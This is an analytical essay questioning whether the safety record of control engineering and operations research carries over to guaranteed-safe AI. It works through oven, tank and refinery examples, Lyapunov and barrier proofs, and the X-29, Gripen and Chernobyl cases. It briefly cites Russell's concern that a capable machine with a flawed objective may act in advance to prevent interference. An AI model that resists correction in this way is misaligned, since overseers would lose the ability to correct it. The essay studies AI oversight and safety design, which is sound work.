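# Limits of the control engineering analogy for guaranteed-safe advanced AI

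## The argument from control engineering to guaranteed-safe AI

Control engineers design devices, such as aircraft autopilots and nuclear reactor controllers, that keep a machine or process behaving as people want while conditions around it change. Operations research, a neighbouring field, uses mathematics to work out how an organisation should use scarce resources, such as which power stations should run at a given hour. In both fields, people specify what a machine should achieve and which limits it must respect, and the machine searches for the best action within those limits.

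Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a way similar to control engineering. An AI system would have a quantitative safety guarantee based on a mathematical model of the world, a written statement of acceptable effects, and a procedure that checks the system against both. Several supporters cite older engineering fields as a precedent. The strength of that precedent depends on which of those fields' methods still work for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment.

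### Control loops and dispatch problems

A kitchen oven has all the parts of a control loop. The chamber and its heating element are the *plant*, the physical process the controller acts on. A thermometer supplies the *measurement*. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements into actions, here "heat at full power below 200°C, otherwise switch off". The *objective* is to stay near 200°C, and the *constraint* is never to exceed, say, 250°C. The loop closes because each action changes the temperature the thermometer reads next.

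Given a model of the oven, an engineer can prove that it respects its limit. Suppose that every ten seconds the chamber loses one per cent of its excess over a kitchen at 20°C, and that the element at full power adds 3 degrees. Write T for the present temperature, and let u be 1 with the element on and 0 with it off. Ten seconds later the temperature is

T′ = T − 0.01(T − 20) + 3u.

When the temperature T is below 200°C, the element is on and the next temperature is 0.99T + 3.2, which is less than 201.2°C. At 200°C or above, the element is off and the oven cools. An oven that starts cold therefore never passes 201.2°C. The proof covers every future moment, but only if the oven behaves as the equation describes. The equation leaves out stuck switches and fat burning in the tray, which are the events people worry about. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), for instance, gives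 ovens that must not burn down the house as an everyday case of safety in control.

Operations research grew out of the planning of military operations in the Second World War, as Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, recount. A typical problem is dispatch. A grid needs 900 megawatts for the next hour. Station A can supply up to 500 at £20 per megawatt-hour, station B up to 400 at £45, and station C up to 600 at £70. The task is to

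minimize 20a + 45b + 70c, subject to a + b + c = 900, 0 ≤ a ≤ 500, 0 ≤ b ≤ 400, 0 ≤ c ≤ 600.

A *solver* is a fixed algorithm that searches a stated set of options for the best value of a stated objective. Here it returns 500, 400 and 0 megawatts, at £28,000 for the hour. If the line from station B can carry only 300 megawatts, the planner adds that constraint and the solver returns 500, 300 and 100, at £30,500. However much computation the solver uses, its output is three numbers inside those ranges. Grid operators once treated such answers as advice and made the adjustments themselves. Dai and colleagues describe how control has since become automatic, so specialists now spend more of their effort on the reserve requirements and operating limits that automatic controllers must meet.

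### What guaranteed-safe AI is

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They object that current practice relies on testing, which can find faults but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI's ChatGPT underwent months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They want developers of dangerous systems to carry the burden of proving them safe, and they build that proof from three components.

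The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a developer can verify only relations between inputs and outputs ("never print this string"), whereas most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes ("nobody gets hurt"). The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, a guaranteed-safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee that these components produce, on three conditions:

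1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation, or something comparable.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs towards including too much.

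The word "all" in the last condition asks a great deal. The oven equation would fail it as soon as the specification mentioned fire.

An appendix restates the definition in symbols. A system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

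The model returns a set to allow for Knightian uncertainty, uncertainty for which nobody has probabilities. If the oven's maker knows only that the element adds between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees, the verifier must check every value in that range, and the proven ceiling rises from 201.2°C to 201.7°C.

The oven fits the formal definition, with the thermostat rule as π, the equation as m, "never above 250°C" as ψ, and the two lines of arithmetic as V. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore does share a structure with control engineering, but this is a weak claim. The definition does not limit the size of the set of states or the set of actions, and it uses the same symbols for a thermostat as for a system that runs a company.

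### The argument and its three possible conclusions

The argument for carrying confidence over from the older fields to AI can be put in five steps. It is a reconstruction from pieces in published work and does not appear in full in any of the works discussed here.

1. In control engineering and operations research, people set the objective and the limits.
2. Machines optimize hard within those limits.
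3. This has been safe for decades.
4. Guaranteed-safe AI has the same structure.
5. So guaranteed-safe AI can be safe too.

Steps 1 and 2 have good support. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" that AI shares with neighbouring fields, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Control theorists minimize a cost function and operations researchers maximize a reward, but these differ largely in sign.

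Step 3 is broadly true, though its supporters tend to assert it more than they measure it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the long history of safety engineering in flight control, engine control and nuclear reactor control, but gives no accident rates. Dalrymple and colleagues give figures for bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. These figures are evidence for the value of theory in engineering generally. They also suggest that a field can need a long run of failures before its record becomes reassuring. Highly engineered machines still go wrong, too. Dai and colleagues cite a recall by the driverless-car company Waymo, disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let its vehicles pass stopped school buses.

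The plainest statement of step 4 comes from outside the guaranteed-safe programme. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed systems that use a world model to predict the results of their actions, then choose the actions that jointly minimize a task objective and a fixed "guardrail" objective that ensures safety. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) calls this identical to model predictive control, a standard method in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the system it controls. A looser version appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), where research on building trustworthy systems follows what the document calls the classic safety engineering framework of specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system to match, and verifying that it does.

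The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. The argument also needs the *transfer premise* that the older machines were safe because people specified limits and the machines optimized within them, and not because of some feature of ovens and power stations that advanced AI lacks. Steps 1 to 4 do not establish this. We would expect the same long record of safe dispatch whether this method is safe for any machine or only for machines that can do nothing except set three numbers.

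The phrase "can be safe" in step 5 has at least three readings, and how much the transfer premise must establish depends on the reading.

The *general conclusion* is that the record of the older fields supports the safety of general AI, which works in the open world on tasks its designers did not foresee. This conclusion needs the transfer premise at full strength. The *bounded conclusion* is that the record supports safety in bounded deployments, where a system works within a stated operating envelope (the range of conditions for which its makers claim the guarantee). The premise then needs to hold only inside the envelope, and part of the engineer's job is to make the envelope resemble the older cases. The *methods conclusion* is only that the older fields supply useful tools. It does not need the transfer premise, since researchers can test a borrowed tool in its new setting.

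### What proponents write

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues supports the conclusion for bounded systems but raises doubts about it for general ones. "Authoring safety specifications is routine in automated controller design", they write, giving examples such as collision avoidance in robots and controllers that keep a drone within a safe region. But they add that specifications become increasingly difficult to write as AI systems operate in more general and open-ended settings. Similarly, they note that engineers have built adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, as for aeroplane controllers, but that this may be impossible for a system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

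The authors mention aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices mainly to set a standard. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety, and so should meet requirements at least as strict. This argument is about what society should demand, and it leaves open whether anyone can meet that demand. The paper nonetheless presents a family of strategies for the AI safety problem as a whole, including systems more intelligent than humans, with worked examples ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. The authors hedge by recommending a portfolio of research in which narrow successes, such as verified sensors, would be worth having even if the ambitious proposals failed.

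The founding document of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, shows the step from narrow to general more clearly. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, imagines advanced AI under rigorous engineering safety measures "like society has come to expect from our critical infrastructure". The programme would use a *gatekeeper*, a workflow that lets an AI system into service only after a checker has accepted a proof about its behaviour. AI models would help people write the world model and the specification, and would search for the proof.

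The programme promises a demonstration in only one or more narrow domains, with electricity grids and supply chains among the candidates. Control engineering and operations research are well established in these areas, and success there would bear on the bounded conclusion. But Dalrymple expects that if all three parts of the programme succeed (the modelling tools, the verified learned controller and a real deployment), they will have shown "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Calling the path "scalable" relies on the transfer premise, which even a successful demonstration on a power grid would not test.

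Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In support, the paper cites optimal control's "rich history of ensuring safety and performance in complex, critical systems". Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware up to social governance, and proposes treating each as having measurable states and available controls. The approach is meant to complement guaranteed-safe proposals that rely on deductive proof. It seeks high-probability bounds, which Perrier thinks are more practical for systems as random as language models.

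The central illustration treats the training of a model as a control loop. The state w is the list of the model's numerical weights, the action u is the update that training applies, and random noise ξ disturbs each step. A behaviour score y, for example a measure of toxicity, is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise v:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ,  yₜ = c·wₜ + vₜ.

For a system this simple, textbook theory gives the optimal feedback rule and the best way to estimate the hidden weights from the score. But the score of a real language model depends on billions of weights in a highly nonlinear way. Perrier calls the example a toy and responds to this objection that robust and stochastic control exist precisely for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can yield safety bounds. They can if someone can also bound the approximation error, but this is hard to do for a language model.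 The paper makes its conclusion about methods plausible, but its appeal to history suggests a stronger conclusion.

Other work uses the tools of control engineering without relying on the field's safety record. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the safety filter, which monitors a controller and changes its intended actions only as much as safety requires, to interactions between people and AI. *From Refusal to Recovery* uses control theory to build guardrails that steer an AI agent's risky outputs towards safe ones, on the grounds that refusing to act is not always safe. The success or failure of either idea would be weak evidence about whether fifty years of safe autopilots bear on general AI.

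The proposal from operations research is more cautious about what carries over. Dai and colleagues (revised May 2026) start from what they call the autonomy paradox, which is that an AI system needs more formal structure as it gains more freedom to act. In their account, the role of operations research changes with the degree of autonomy. When a human decides, it serves as a solver. When a learning system proposes actions, it serves as a guardrail that checks each proposal against hard constraints, repairs it if necessary and falls back on a conservative policy when monitoring detects trouble. When the system acts alone, operations research serves as the architect, setting the permitted actions, the objectives and the rules for returning control to people.

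Their main mathematical tool is a game between a designer and an adversary. The designer picks a decision rule θ, the adversary picks the least favourable probability distribution P from a set 𝒫(P₀) of plausible departures from the forecast P₀, and the designer wants the lowest expected loss C in that worst case:

min over θ of max over P in 𝒫(P₀) of E[C(θ, x)], where x is drawn from P.

For the grid, this would mean choosing reserves that perform acceptably under the worst credible pattern of demand and breakdowns, regardless of the average forecast. These reserves protect only against the possibilities in the set 𝒫(P₀), and a person has to decide what that set includes.

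Dai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint. *Structural* constraints, such as the capacity of a line or the balance of supply and demand, determine whether an action is feasible. *Semantic* constraints concern attributes and preferences, such as whether an output is fair. The decades of experience in operations research are mostly with structural constraints, while a specification against "harm" looks much more like a semantic one. Dai and colleagues describe their article as conceptual, confine it to operational domains such as logistics and power, and judge present generative AI unfit to run such domains without added structure. The article therefore supports only the bounded conclusion.

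Russell, a co-author of the 2024 paper, raises the sharpest doubt about the general conclusion. He says that control theory, operations research and AI share a standard model, but argues that this model becomes untenable once machines are capable and work in the real world, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine pursuing a flawed objective may even act in advance to prevent interference. If he is right, the resemblance in steps 1 and 2 is a reason for alarm.

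Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI can partly answer this objection. A safety specification is a limit and need not be a goal, and Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy it completely, which leaves no pressure to push it further. The oven similarly has a target of 200°C and a separate limit of 250°C. But people also have to write the limit, and they can leave things out of it as easily as out of a goal.

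### Where the cases differ

Whether the transfer premise holds depends on four differences between the older machines and a *general-purpose optimizer*, a system that can pursue many kinds of goal by means its designers did not list in advance. First, the oven's *model* is a single equation that anybody with a thermometer can check, whereas an AI system that advises people would need a world model with people in it. Second, the *objective* and its constraints are expressed in pounds and megawatts in the dispatch problem, but in contested words like "harm" in the general case. Third, the *optimizer* that dispatches power stations is a fixed algorithm that can reach its goal only through the options on its list. Fourth, the *action space*, the set of all outputs that affect the surroundings, is on or off for the oven and three bounded numbers for the grid, but for a system that writes text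 and code it includes nearly anything that text and code can bring about.

These differences matter more in some cases than in others, because strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. For example, if the oven had a weaker element that added only 2 degrees every ten seconds, and heat loss stayed the same, the temperature would level off at 220°C on full power. The oven would then stay within the 250°C limit under any controller, including a very capable one whose goal was to start a fire.

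## How controllers and solvers earn their guarantees

Unlike the oven with the weak element, many industrial plants can reach dangerous states, so engineers want to show that the controller will always keep them out of those states. Control theorists do this by proving that no single step that starts in a safe region can end outside it. It follows that no sequence of steps starting in the region can leave it, however long the sequence runs.

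Operations researchers have a different kind of proof, which shows that no answer is better than the solver's. Both kinds are rigorous and often easy to check. But many of the controllers behind the good safety record never had such a proof, and the argument from that record to guaranteed-safe AI depends on how much of the record is due to proofs.

### Lyapunov functions, invariant sets and barrier certificates

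Let x be the state of a plant, u = k(x) the action that the controller k chooses in that state, and x′ = f(x, u) the state one step later. A *Lyapunov function* V gives every state a number that works like a distance from the target state p. It has to satisfy

V(p) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  and  V(x′) < V(x) whenever x ≠ p.

Each step then lowers V. If f and V are continuous and the state stays within a closed, bounded region, the plant converges on p. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* uses the weaker condition V(x′) ≤ V(x), which stops the state from moving away from the target but does not by itself bring it there. Before designing a controller, engineers look for a *control Lyapunov function*, a function whose value some available action can lower from every state.

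The survey's worked example is an oven whose heater runs at a constant power, and the oven from the previous section will do as well. At 60 per cent power its element adds 1.8 degrees every ten seconds, which gives T′ = 0.99T + 2, or

T′ − 200 = 0.99(T − 200).

So the distance from the target temperature, V(T) = |T − 200|, is a Lyapunov function, and it shrinks by one per cent every ten seconds from any starting temperature. A cold oven is within five degrees of its target after an hour.

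Convergence is not yet safety, because a plant can reach its target by way of a dangerous state. For safety an engineer needs an *invariant set*, a set of states that the plant never leaves under the assumed disturbances. Write w for the disturbance and W for the set of disturbances that the engineer is willing to assume. A set S is invariant under the controller k if

f(x, k(x), w) is in S for every x in S and every w in W.

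A plant that starts in an invariant set S stays there, so it is safe if S contains no unsafe state. Without disturbances, the states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant set for any Lyapunov function V and any positive number c.

A *barrier certificate* expresses the same idea as a function B whose sign separates the states the plant can reach from those it must avoid:

B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state, B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, for every w in W.

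A barrier certificate does not show that the plant does anything useful. Even an oven that is never switched on has one. Engineers find V and B by hand, by numerical optimization or, more recently, by training neural networks to propose them. The search can be hard, but checking a finished certificate only means checking a few inequalities.

### A water tank worked in full

Consider a tank in which x is the deviation of the water level from its desired value, in units that make |x| ≤ 1 the safe range. A valve adds or removes water (u), and other users of the system disturb the level by an unknown amount (w):

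x′ = x + u + w,  |u| ≤ 0.3,  |w| ≤ 0.1.

The controller is u = −0.2x, so it corrects a fifth of the deviation at each step. Inside the safe range this asks for at most 0.2 from a valve that can deliver 0.3, so the valve can always obey. Substituting the controller into the equation gives x′ = 0.8x + w, and therefore

|x′| ≤ 0.8|x| + |w| ≤ 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

Any level in the safe range leads to another level in the safe range, with 0.1 to spare, so the range is invariant and B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate for it. The function V(x) = |x| must fall whenever |x| is above 0.5, because 0.8|x| + 0.1 is then less than |x|. The controller therefore brings the level towards a band between −0.5 and 0.5, but the level is not guaranteed to reach the exact target while the disturbance continues.

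If the disturbance can reach 0.25, the bound becomes 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 and the proof fails. A better argument can sometimes prove safety where a crude one fails, but not here. If the disturbance stays at 0.25, a tank that starts at its desired level follows xₙ = 1.25(1 − 0.8ⁿ) and leaves the safe range at the eighth step, even though the valve and the controller work exactly as before.

With a stronger controller, u = −0.3x, the proof holds again because the bound is 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95. No controller can succeed if the disturbance exceeds 0.3, because at x = 1 the valve removes at most 0.3 while the disturbance adds more. These results are mathematically exact, but the engineer has to rely on measurements, operating records or judgement to decide whether the true limit on the disturbance is 0.1 or 0.25.

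### Robust and predictive control

*Robust control* is the design of controllers that work for every disturbance and every plant in a stated set. Suppose the tank's valve may deliver only a fraction δ of the flow the controller commands, where δ is between 0.7 and 1. The next level is (1 − 0.2δ)x + w, and in the worst case, δ = 0.7, the bound is 0.86 + 0.1 = 0.96. One proof covers all these valves, and the argument would still hold if the valve lost half its effect. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI uses sets of probability distributions for the same purpose.

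In *model predictive control*, which LeCun compares to his own design for AI, the controller measures the current state x₀ at each step and solves

minimize ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + F(x_N)

subject to x_{j+1} = f(x_j, u_j), with every u_j in U, every x_j in X, and x_N in X_f.

Here ℓ is the cost of a single step, N is the number of steps in the plan, U is the set of permitted actions, and X is the set of safe states. The controller carries out only the first action, u₀, then measures the plant and solves the problem again.

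The last terms, F and X_f, are needed because a planner with a short horizon can steer into a position from which no safe plan exists. To prevent this, the designer picks a terminal set X_f that is invariant under some simple controller. If a valid plan exists now, then after its first action, the rest of the plan followed by one step of the simple controller is a valid plan for the next round. By induction, a valid plan always exists, a property called recursive feasibility. If the designer also chooses F so that each step of the simple controller lowers it by at least the cost ℓ, then the best achievable total cost falls from round to round and serves as a Lyapunov function. Stability is much harder to prove without a terminal cost. *Stability of Finite Horizon Optimisation based Control without Terminal Weight* (Chen, 2020) calls this a well-known challenging problem and solves it for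 cases in which a related one-step cost function is a control Lyapunov function.

The induction depends on the plant reaching the state the model predicted. If the tank's owner earns more when the level is higher, a predictive controller that ignores disturbances plans for a level of exactly 1, the upper limit, and a disturbance of 0.1 takes the real level to 1.1. The planning problem then has no solution, because its starting state already breaks the constraint. A robust controller would plan for no more than 0.9 to leave room for the disturbance. In *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden treat a subtler case, in which the controller uses a forecast of the disturbance. Even then, the controller can lose its guarantees of feasibility and stability under a persistent disturbance unless the designer modifies the terminal conditions.

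### What a solver's certificate shows

In operations research, a certificate usually concerns the quality of an answer. Let x and y now be the amounts of two fuels that a refinery makes, in thousands of tonnes, with profits of 3 and 2 per unit. One production line can handle 4 units in total, and the storage tank for the first fuel holds 2. The task is to

maximize 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

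A solver returns x = 2 and y = 2, for a profit of 10. To convince someone who distrusts the solver, it is enough to supply two numbers, 2 for the line and 1 for the tank. Multiply each limit by its number and add the results:

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + 1·x ≤ 2·4 + 1·2 = 10.

No permitted plan can earn more than 10, and this one earns 10, so it is optimal. The two numbers are *dual prices*. They also show the value of extra capacity, since a small increase in the line's capacity would raise profit by 2 per unit. In general, any nonnegative prices p and q with p + q ≥ 3 and p ≥ 2 prove that profit cannot exceed 4p + 2q. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that if a problem has an optimum, some choice of prices gives a bound equal to it.

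When a solver produces a proof that can be checked separately, the person checking it does not need to know how the solver works or whether anyone has tampered with it. This is attractive for AI safety, and the gatekeeper in the Safeguarded AI programme depends on the same separation between finding a proof and checking it.

The dual prices certify only that the plan is the best one in the model, and a quick comparison with the model's limits shows only that it is feasible there. Neither check shows that the plan is safe in the world. If the tank in fact holds 1.8 units, the plan overfills it, even though every line of the certificate is still correct. Optimization makes such errors more harmful because the best plan reaches both limits, as the positive dual prices show, and a mistake in a limit does harm there. If the first fuel gives off a toxic vapour that no constraint covers, the vapour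 has no effect on how much of that fuel the plan makes.

### How much industrial control had proofs

Predictive control is a good test of whether such proofs explain the safety record, since it is widespread and close in structure to guaranteed-safe AI. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications up to the end of 1999, about twice as many as in their previous survey. Refineries accounted for 67 per cent of those that the vendors classified. The count is rough because vendors decided for themselves what an application was. A controller for an olefins plant with 603 outputs and 283 inputs counted once, and so might an engine controller installed in thousands of cars. The figures leave out many systems that companies built for themselves and include no accident rates.

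Few of these products came with the kind of proof set out above. Qin and Badgwell conclude that the algorithms for linear models, by far the most common, "are not nominally stabilizing", meaning that they did not guarantee stability even with a perfect model. DMC-plus came closest to being an exception. It heavily penalized the last planned move, which on a stable process acts roughly like a terminal constraint, and it switched itself off if the plan ended too far from its target. For the other products, engineers tuned the controller and ran simulations before putting it into service, although, as Qin and Badgwell point out, nobody can simulate every combination of active constraints. Every vendor but one relied on brute-force simulation to assess the effect of model errors. Qin and Badgwell did not count the installations with formal proofs, so the exact share is unknown, but their description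 of the products suggests that it was small.

The limits were also less strict than the analogy suggests. Most products treated limits on actuators as hard but limits on the state of the process as soft, meaning the controller could cross them at a penalty. This was reasonable because enforcing a hard limit on an output can make some processes unstable, and after a large disturbance there may be no plan that meets every limit, as with the tank at 1.1. Two products with hard output limits ranked them by priority and dropped the least important when they could not all be met. The second step of the argument from control engineering, that machines optimize hard within limits people set, is therefore only partly true of its most widely used example.

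According to Qin and Badgwell, industrial practitioners did not see closed-loop stability as a serious problem. They wanted to know which variables to control, when a model was good enough, and how to diagnose poor controller performance. They may have been confident partly because most of the processes tolerated control errors. Two of the main products used a type of model that can represent only stable processes, which settle down when left alone. Predictive controllers also worked through simpler controllers, adjusting their targets about once a minute while the simpler controllers adjusted the valves every second. However, much of the financial benefit came from reducing margin, since a controller that holds a temperature more steadily lets the operator move the target closer to the limit.

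These findings describe industry in 1999. Later surveys by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), the field's main international body, suggest that the methods with the strongest guarantees against model error remained less influential. IFAC (2019) reported that about two-thirds of respondents credited predictive control with high impact, but only about a quarter said the same of robust control, which IFAC counted among the "crown jewels of control theory" in its newsletter. In findings from 66 respondents that IFAC (2018) presented a few months earlier, the perceived impact of robust control was low in aerospace and minimal in other industries. These are opinions from a small sample, and engineers may get robustness from cautious tuning without calling it robust control. Still, *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Di Cairano and colleagues, 2020) describes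 a broad consensus that practitioners and academic researchers interact too little, which makes it less likely that academic proofs were an unrecognized source of industrial safety.

Academic researchers have tried to narrow the gap. The thesis *Design and Certification of Industrial Predictive Controllers* develops tests that engineers can apply to a finished design to find out whether a controller without terminal conditions will always have a feasible plan. Like the tank proof, the tests rely on invariant sets. A controller may need such a test because engineers can complete its design without proving that a feasible plan will always exist.

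### Stein's lecture and the limits of proof

A poorly tuned refinery controller often wastes money before it hurts anyone. Aircraft and reactors leave less room for error, so one might expect proof to matter more there. In the first Bode Lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein (1989) argued that fundamental limits apply to any controller, whatever method produced it. In the published version, Stein (2003) worried that control engineers were taking charge of more dangerous plants while their journals and conferences increasingly emphasized abstract mathematics over its physical consequences.

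The central result in the lecture dates back to the engineer Hendrik Bode. Feedback reduces the effect of some disturbances and magnifies that of others, depending on how fast they vary. The sensitivity |s(jω)| measures this at each frequency ω, with values below 1 meaning improvement and values above 1 meaning deterioration. For a loop with one input and one output, and with physically realistic limits on its speed,

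∫₀^∞ ln|s(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p),

where the sum runs over the unstable poles p, the rates at which deviations grow when nothing corrects them. If there are none, the right-hand side is zero, and every improvement at one frequency costs an equal deterioration at another. If there are some, the deterioration exceeds the improvement. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) draws the same conclusion in the words "there is no free lunch".

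Real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. The controller's amplification of disturbances has to fit below that frequency, though in theory a designer could spread it thinly over an infinite range. Stein's example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds its unstable pole was 6 per second, so an uncorrected error would grow about four-hundredfold in a second. The flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Even a controller that spread the amplification evenly over that range would magnify disturbances by a factor of e^(6π/40), or about 1.6. The aircraft also needed good performance at low frequencies, which raises the smallest possible factor to about 1.75.

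No controller could get below 1.75, which was too high for the military specification. Stein calculated that the best achievable phase margin, a measure of how much extra delay a loop can tolerate, was about 35 degrees, but the specification required 45. Several teams using modern design software had searched for an acceptable controller, and they learned only late in the project that none existed. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the specification, and it then completed 374 test flights without incident. That record can't be credited to the strict limits engineers had set, because the aircraft did not meet them.

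Stein also warns that an unstable plant with limited actuators is stable only near its target. Suppose that each deviation in the tank's level grows by half at every step, so that x′ = 1.5x + u + w, with the same limits on the valve and the disturbance. If x is above 0.4, the worst disturbance moves the level further from the target even with the valve at its limit, since 1.5x − 0.3 + 0.1 is greater than x. Above 0.6, the level diverges even without a disturbance. Neither threshold would appear in a proof that assumes an unlimited valve.

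The Swedish fighter JAS 39 Gripen had an accident of this kind in February 1989, when a prototype crashed on landing in one of its first test flights. The control hardware had apparently worked. The cause was an unstable oscillation in which the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and could no longer follow the controller's commands. By the time Stein gave his lecture ten months later, engineers had redesigned the control laws to fix the problem. They assumed the redesign had removed the fault, and their tests did not reveal otherwise, but in August 1993 the Gripen had a second accident with similar causes. A further redesign succeeded, and by 1996 the manufacturer had delivered 30 aircraft.

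### Chernobyl and the edge of the operating envelope

The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 had a similar structure on a far larger scale. At low power, the reactor had a dangerous feedback loop in which more steam in its tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At its normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects outweighed this feedback and kept the reactor stable. Its operating rules therefore forbade sustained running below 700 megawatts. In control terms, this written rule marked the edge of the plant's safe operating envelope.

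Stein's account of the events draws on a seminar by the nuclear scientist Herbert Kouts, but the control interpretation is Stein's own. In this account, the operators had lowered the power for a test of the electrical system. During a change of detectors, an operator failed to engage the mode that holds power steady, and output fell to 30 megawatts. To bring it back up to 200, they withdrew control rods, which damp the reaction. They later withdrew more, until only six to eight remained, although the rules required at least 30. They also disabled two sets of circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the test began, steam built up and the automatic controller drove in all the rods available to it at full speed, but their effect was too small and came too late. Power rose to an estimated hundred times the rated level and destroyed the reactor.

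No valve or electronic box had failed at Chernobyl. This matters because older methods of hazard analysis assume that component failures cause accidents, as Leveson points out in *My 36 Years in System Safety*. The power controller acted as designed, but in a state from which its actuators could not recover. The last barrier was the automatic shutdown circuits, and Stein judges that they would have had time to save the plant if the operators had not been able to turn them off. He blames the designers as well as the operators, because the designers prohibited low-power operation on paper without insisting on reliable hardware to enforce the rule.

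A proof of stability at normal power would have been correct but would have made no difference that night. Guarantees that hold only inside an operating envelope share this weakness, because something the proof does not cover has to keep the plant inside the envelope. In the tank example, that would be the person who made sure the disturbance stayed below 0.1.

In *Respect the Unstable, Scale and Constraints in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Theodorou (2025) asks whether AI research has reached the point that control engineering had reached in 1989, with impressive methods that are losing touch with their physical consequences. Theodorou is sympathetic to the control approach and favours decision-making systems built on explicit optimization and constraints, but still recommends an obsession with rigorous real-world testing and distrusts claims that rest on simulation alone.

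### Where the safety record comes from

If proof explains only part of the record, other practices must explain the rest. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) lists the steps of traditional safety engineering. Engineers define the conditions in which the system will work, list the possible harms with their severity and probability, and decide what risk society will accept. Dietterich's example of an acceptable risk is one death in 10⁸ hours for a lorry on a motorway. Engineers then break the design into parts, add protections such as duplicate subsystems, test the result, obtain certification and monitor the system in use. Formal checks are one method of verification in this list, alongside simulation studies and trials of the real system.

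Some of the protection comes from the plant itself. The European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor* explains that although the equations of the chain reaction are inherently unstable, the fuel and the moderator (the material that slows the neutrons) give commonly used reactors stabilizing properties. As with the oven with the weak element, some of the safety would remain if the controller were poor.

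Redundancy protects against hardware failures. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment of the time failed once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. Aircraft therefore carry several copies of the control system, which vote on each command. With three copies, each failing once in 10,000 hours, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 10⁸ if the failures are independent. Redundancy can thus bring the risk close to the level in Dietterich's example without any theorem about the control law.

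But a design error is present in every copy, so all the copies will issue the same wrong command. For this reason, the X-29 carried three analogue backup channels with simpler control laws, and the Airbus A320 used two makes of processor, with software written by different teams in different programming languages. Stein wrote in 2003 that the A320 had built up a strong safety record after a shaky start. Several copies of one AI model that checked one another's work would also share their design errors.

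Much of a system's safety also depends on people and institutions. Dietterich adopts Leveson's view that safety is a control problem in which the controller consists of the organisations that build and run a system, together with its regulators and elected officials. A proof about the control law covers one component of this larger loop. The disturbances include budget cuts, staff reductions and unforeseen hazards. Systems tend to drift towards the edge of safety, and today only people detect and correct this drift. On this view a design is never finished, because each near miss or accident may require a change to it.

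The third step of the argument from control engineering still largely holds, since the older machines have mostly been safe. The transfer premise, that they were safe because of their specified limits, is now weaker. Refineries often had soft limits on the process and rarely had proofs. The X-29 flew safely despite missing its specification, and at Chernobyl nothing enforced the written limit. Specified limits surely helped in many cases, but the record does not show how much of the safety came from them rather than from stable plants, safety margins, tests, interlocks and alert operators.

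Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI could reply that they are asking for more than the refineries had, since a system with a verified proof and the usual protections should be safer than one with the protections alone. That is a reasonable argument for proofs, but the good record of plants without proofs cannot show that proofs make a system safe, still less that they would be enough without the other protections.

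AI systems can have the other protections too, and in a bounded deployment they should have most of them. An AI system that runs part of a power grid can have tight operating limits, independent shutdown circuits, a simple backup controller and staff who know the equipment. Redesign after accidents is harder to apply to systems that could do large-scale damage. The Gripen's engineers needed two accidents and two redesigns to get the control laws right, and they could continue because each failure was confined to a single aircraft.

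## Problem size, structure and the cost of proof

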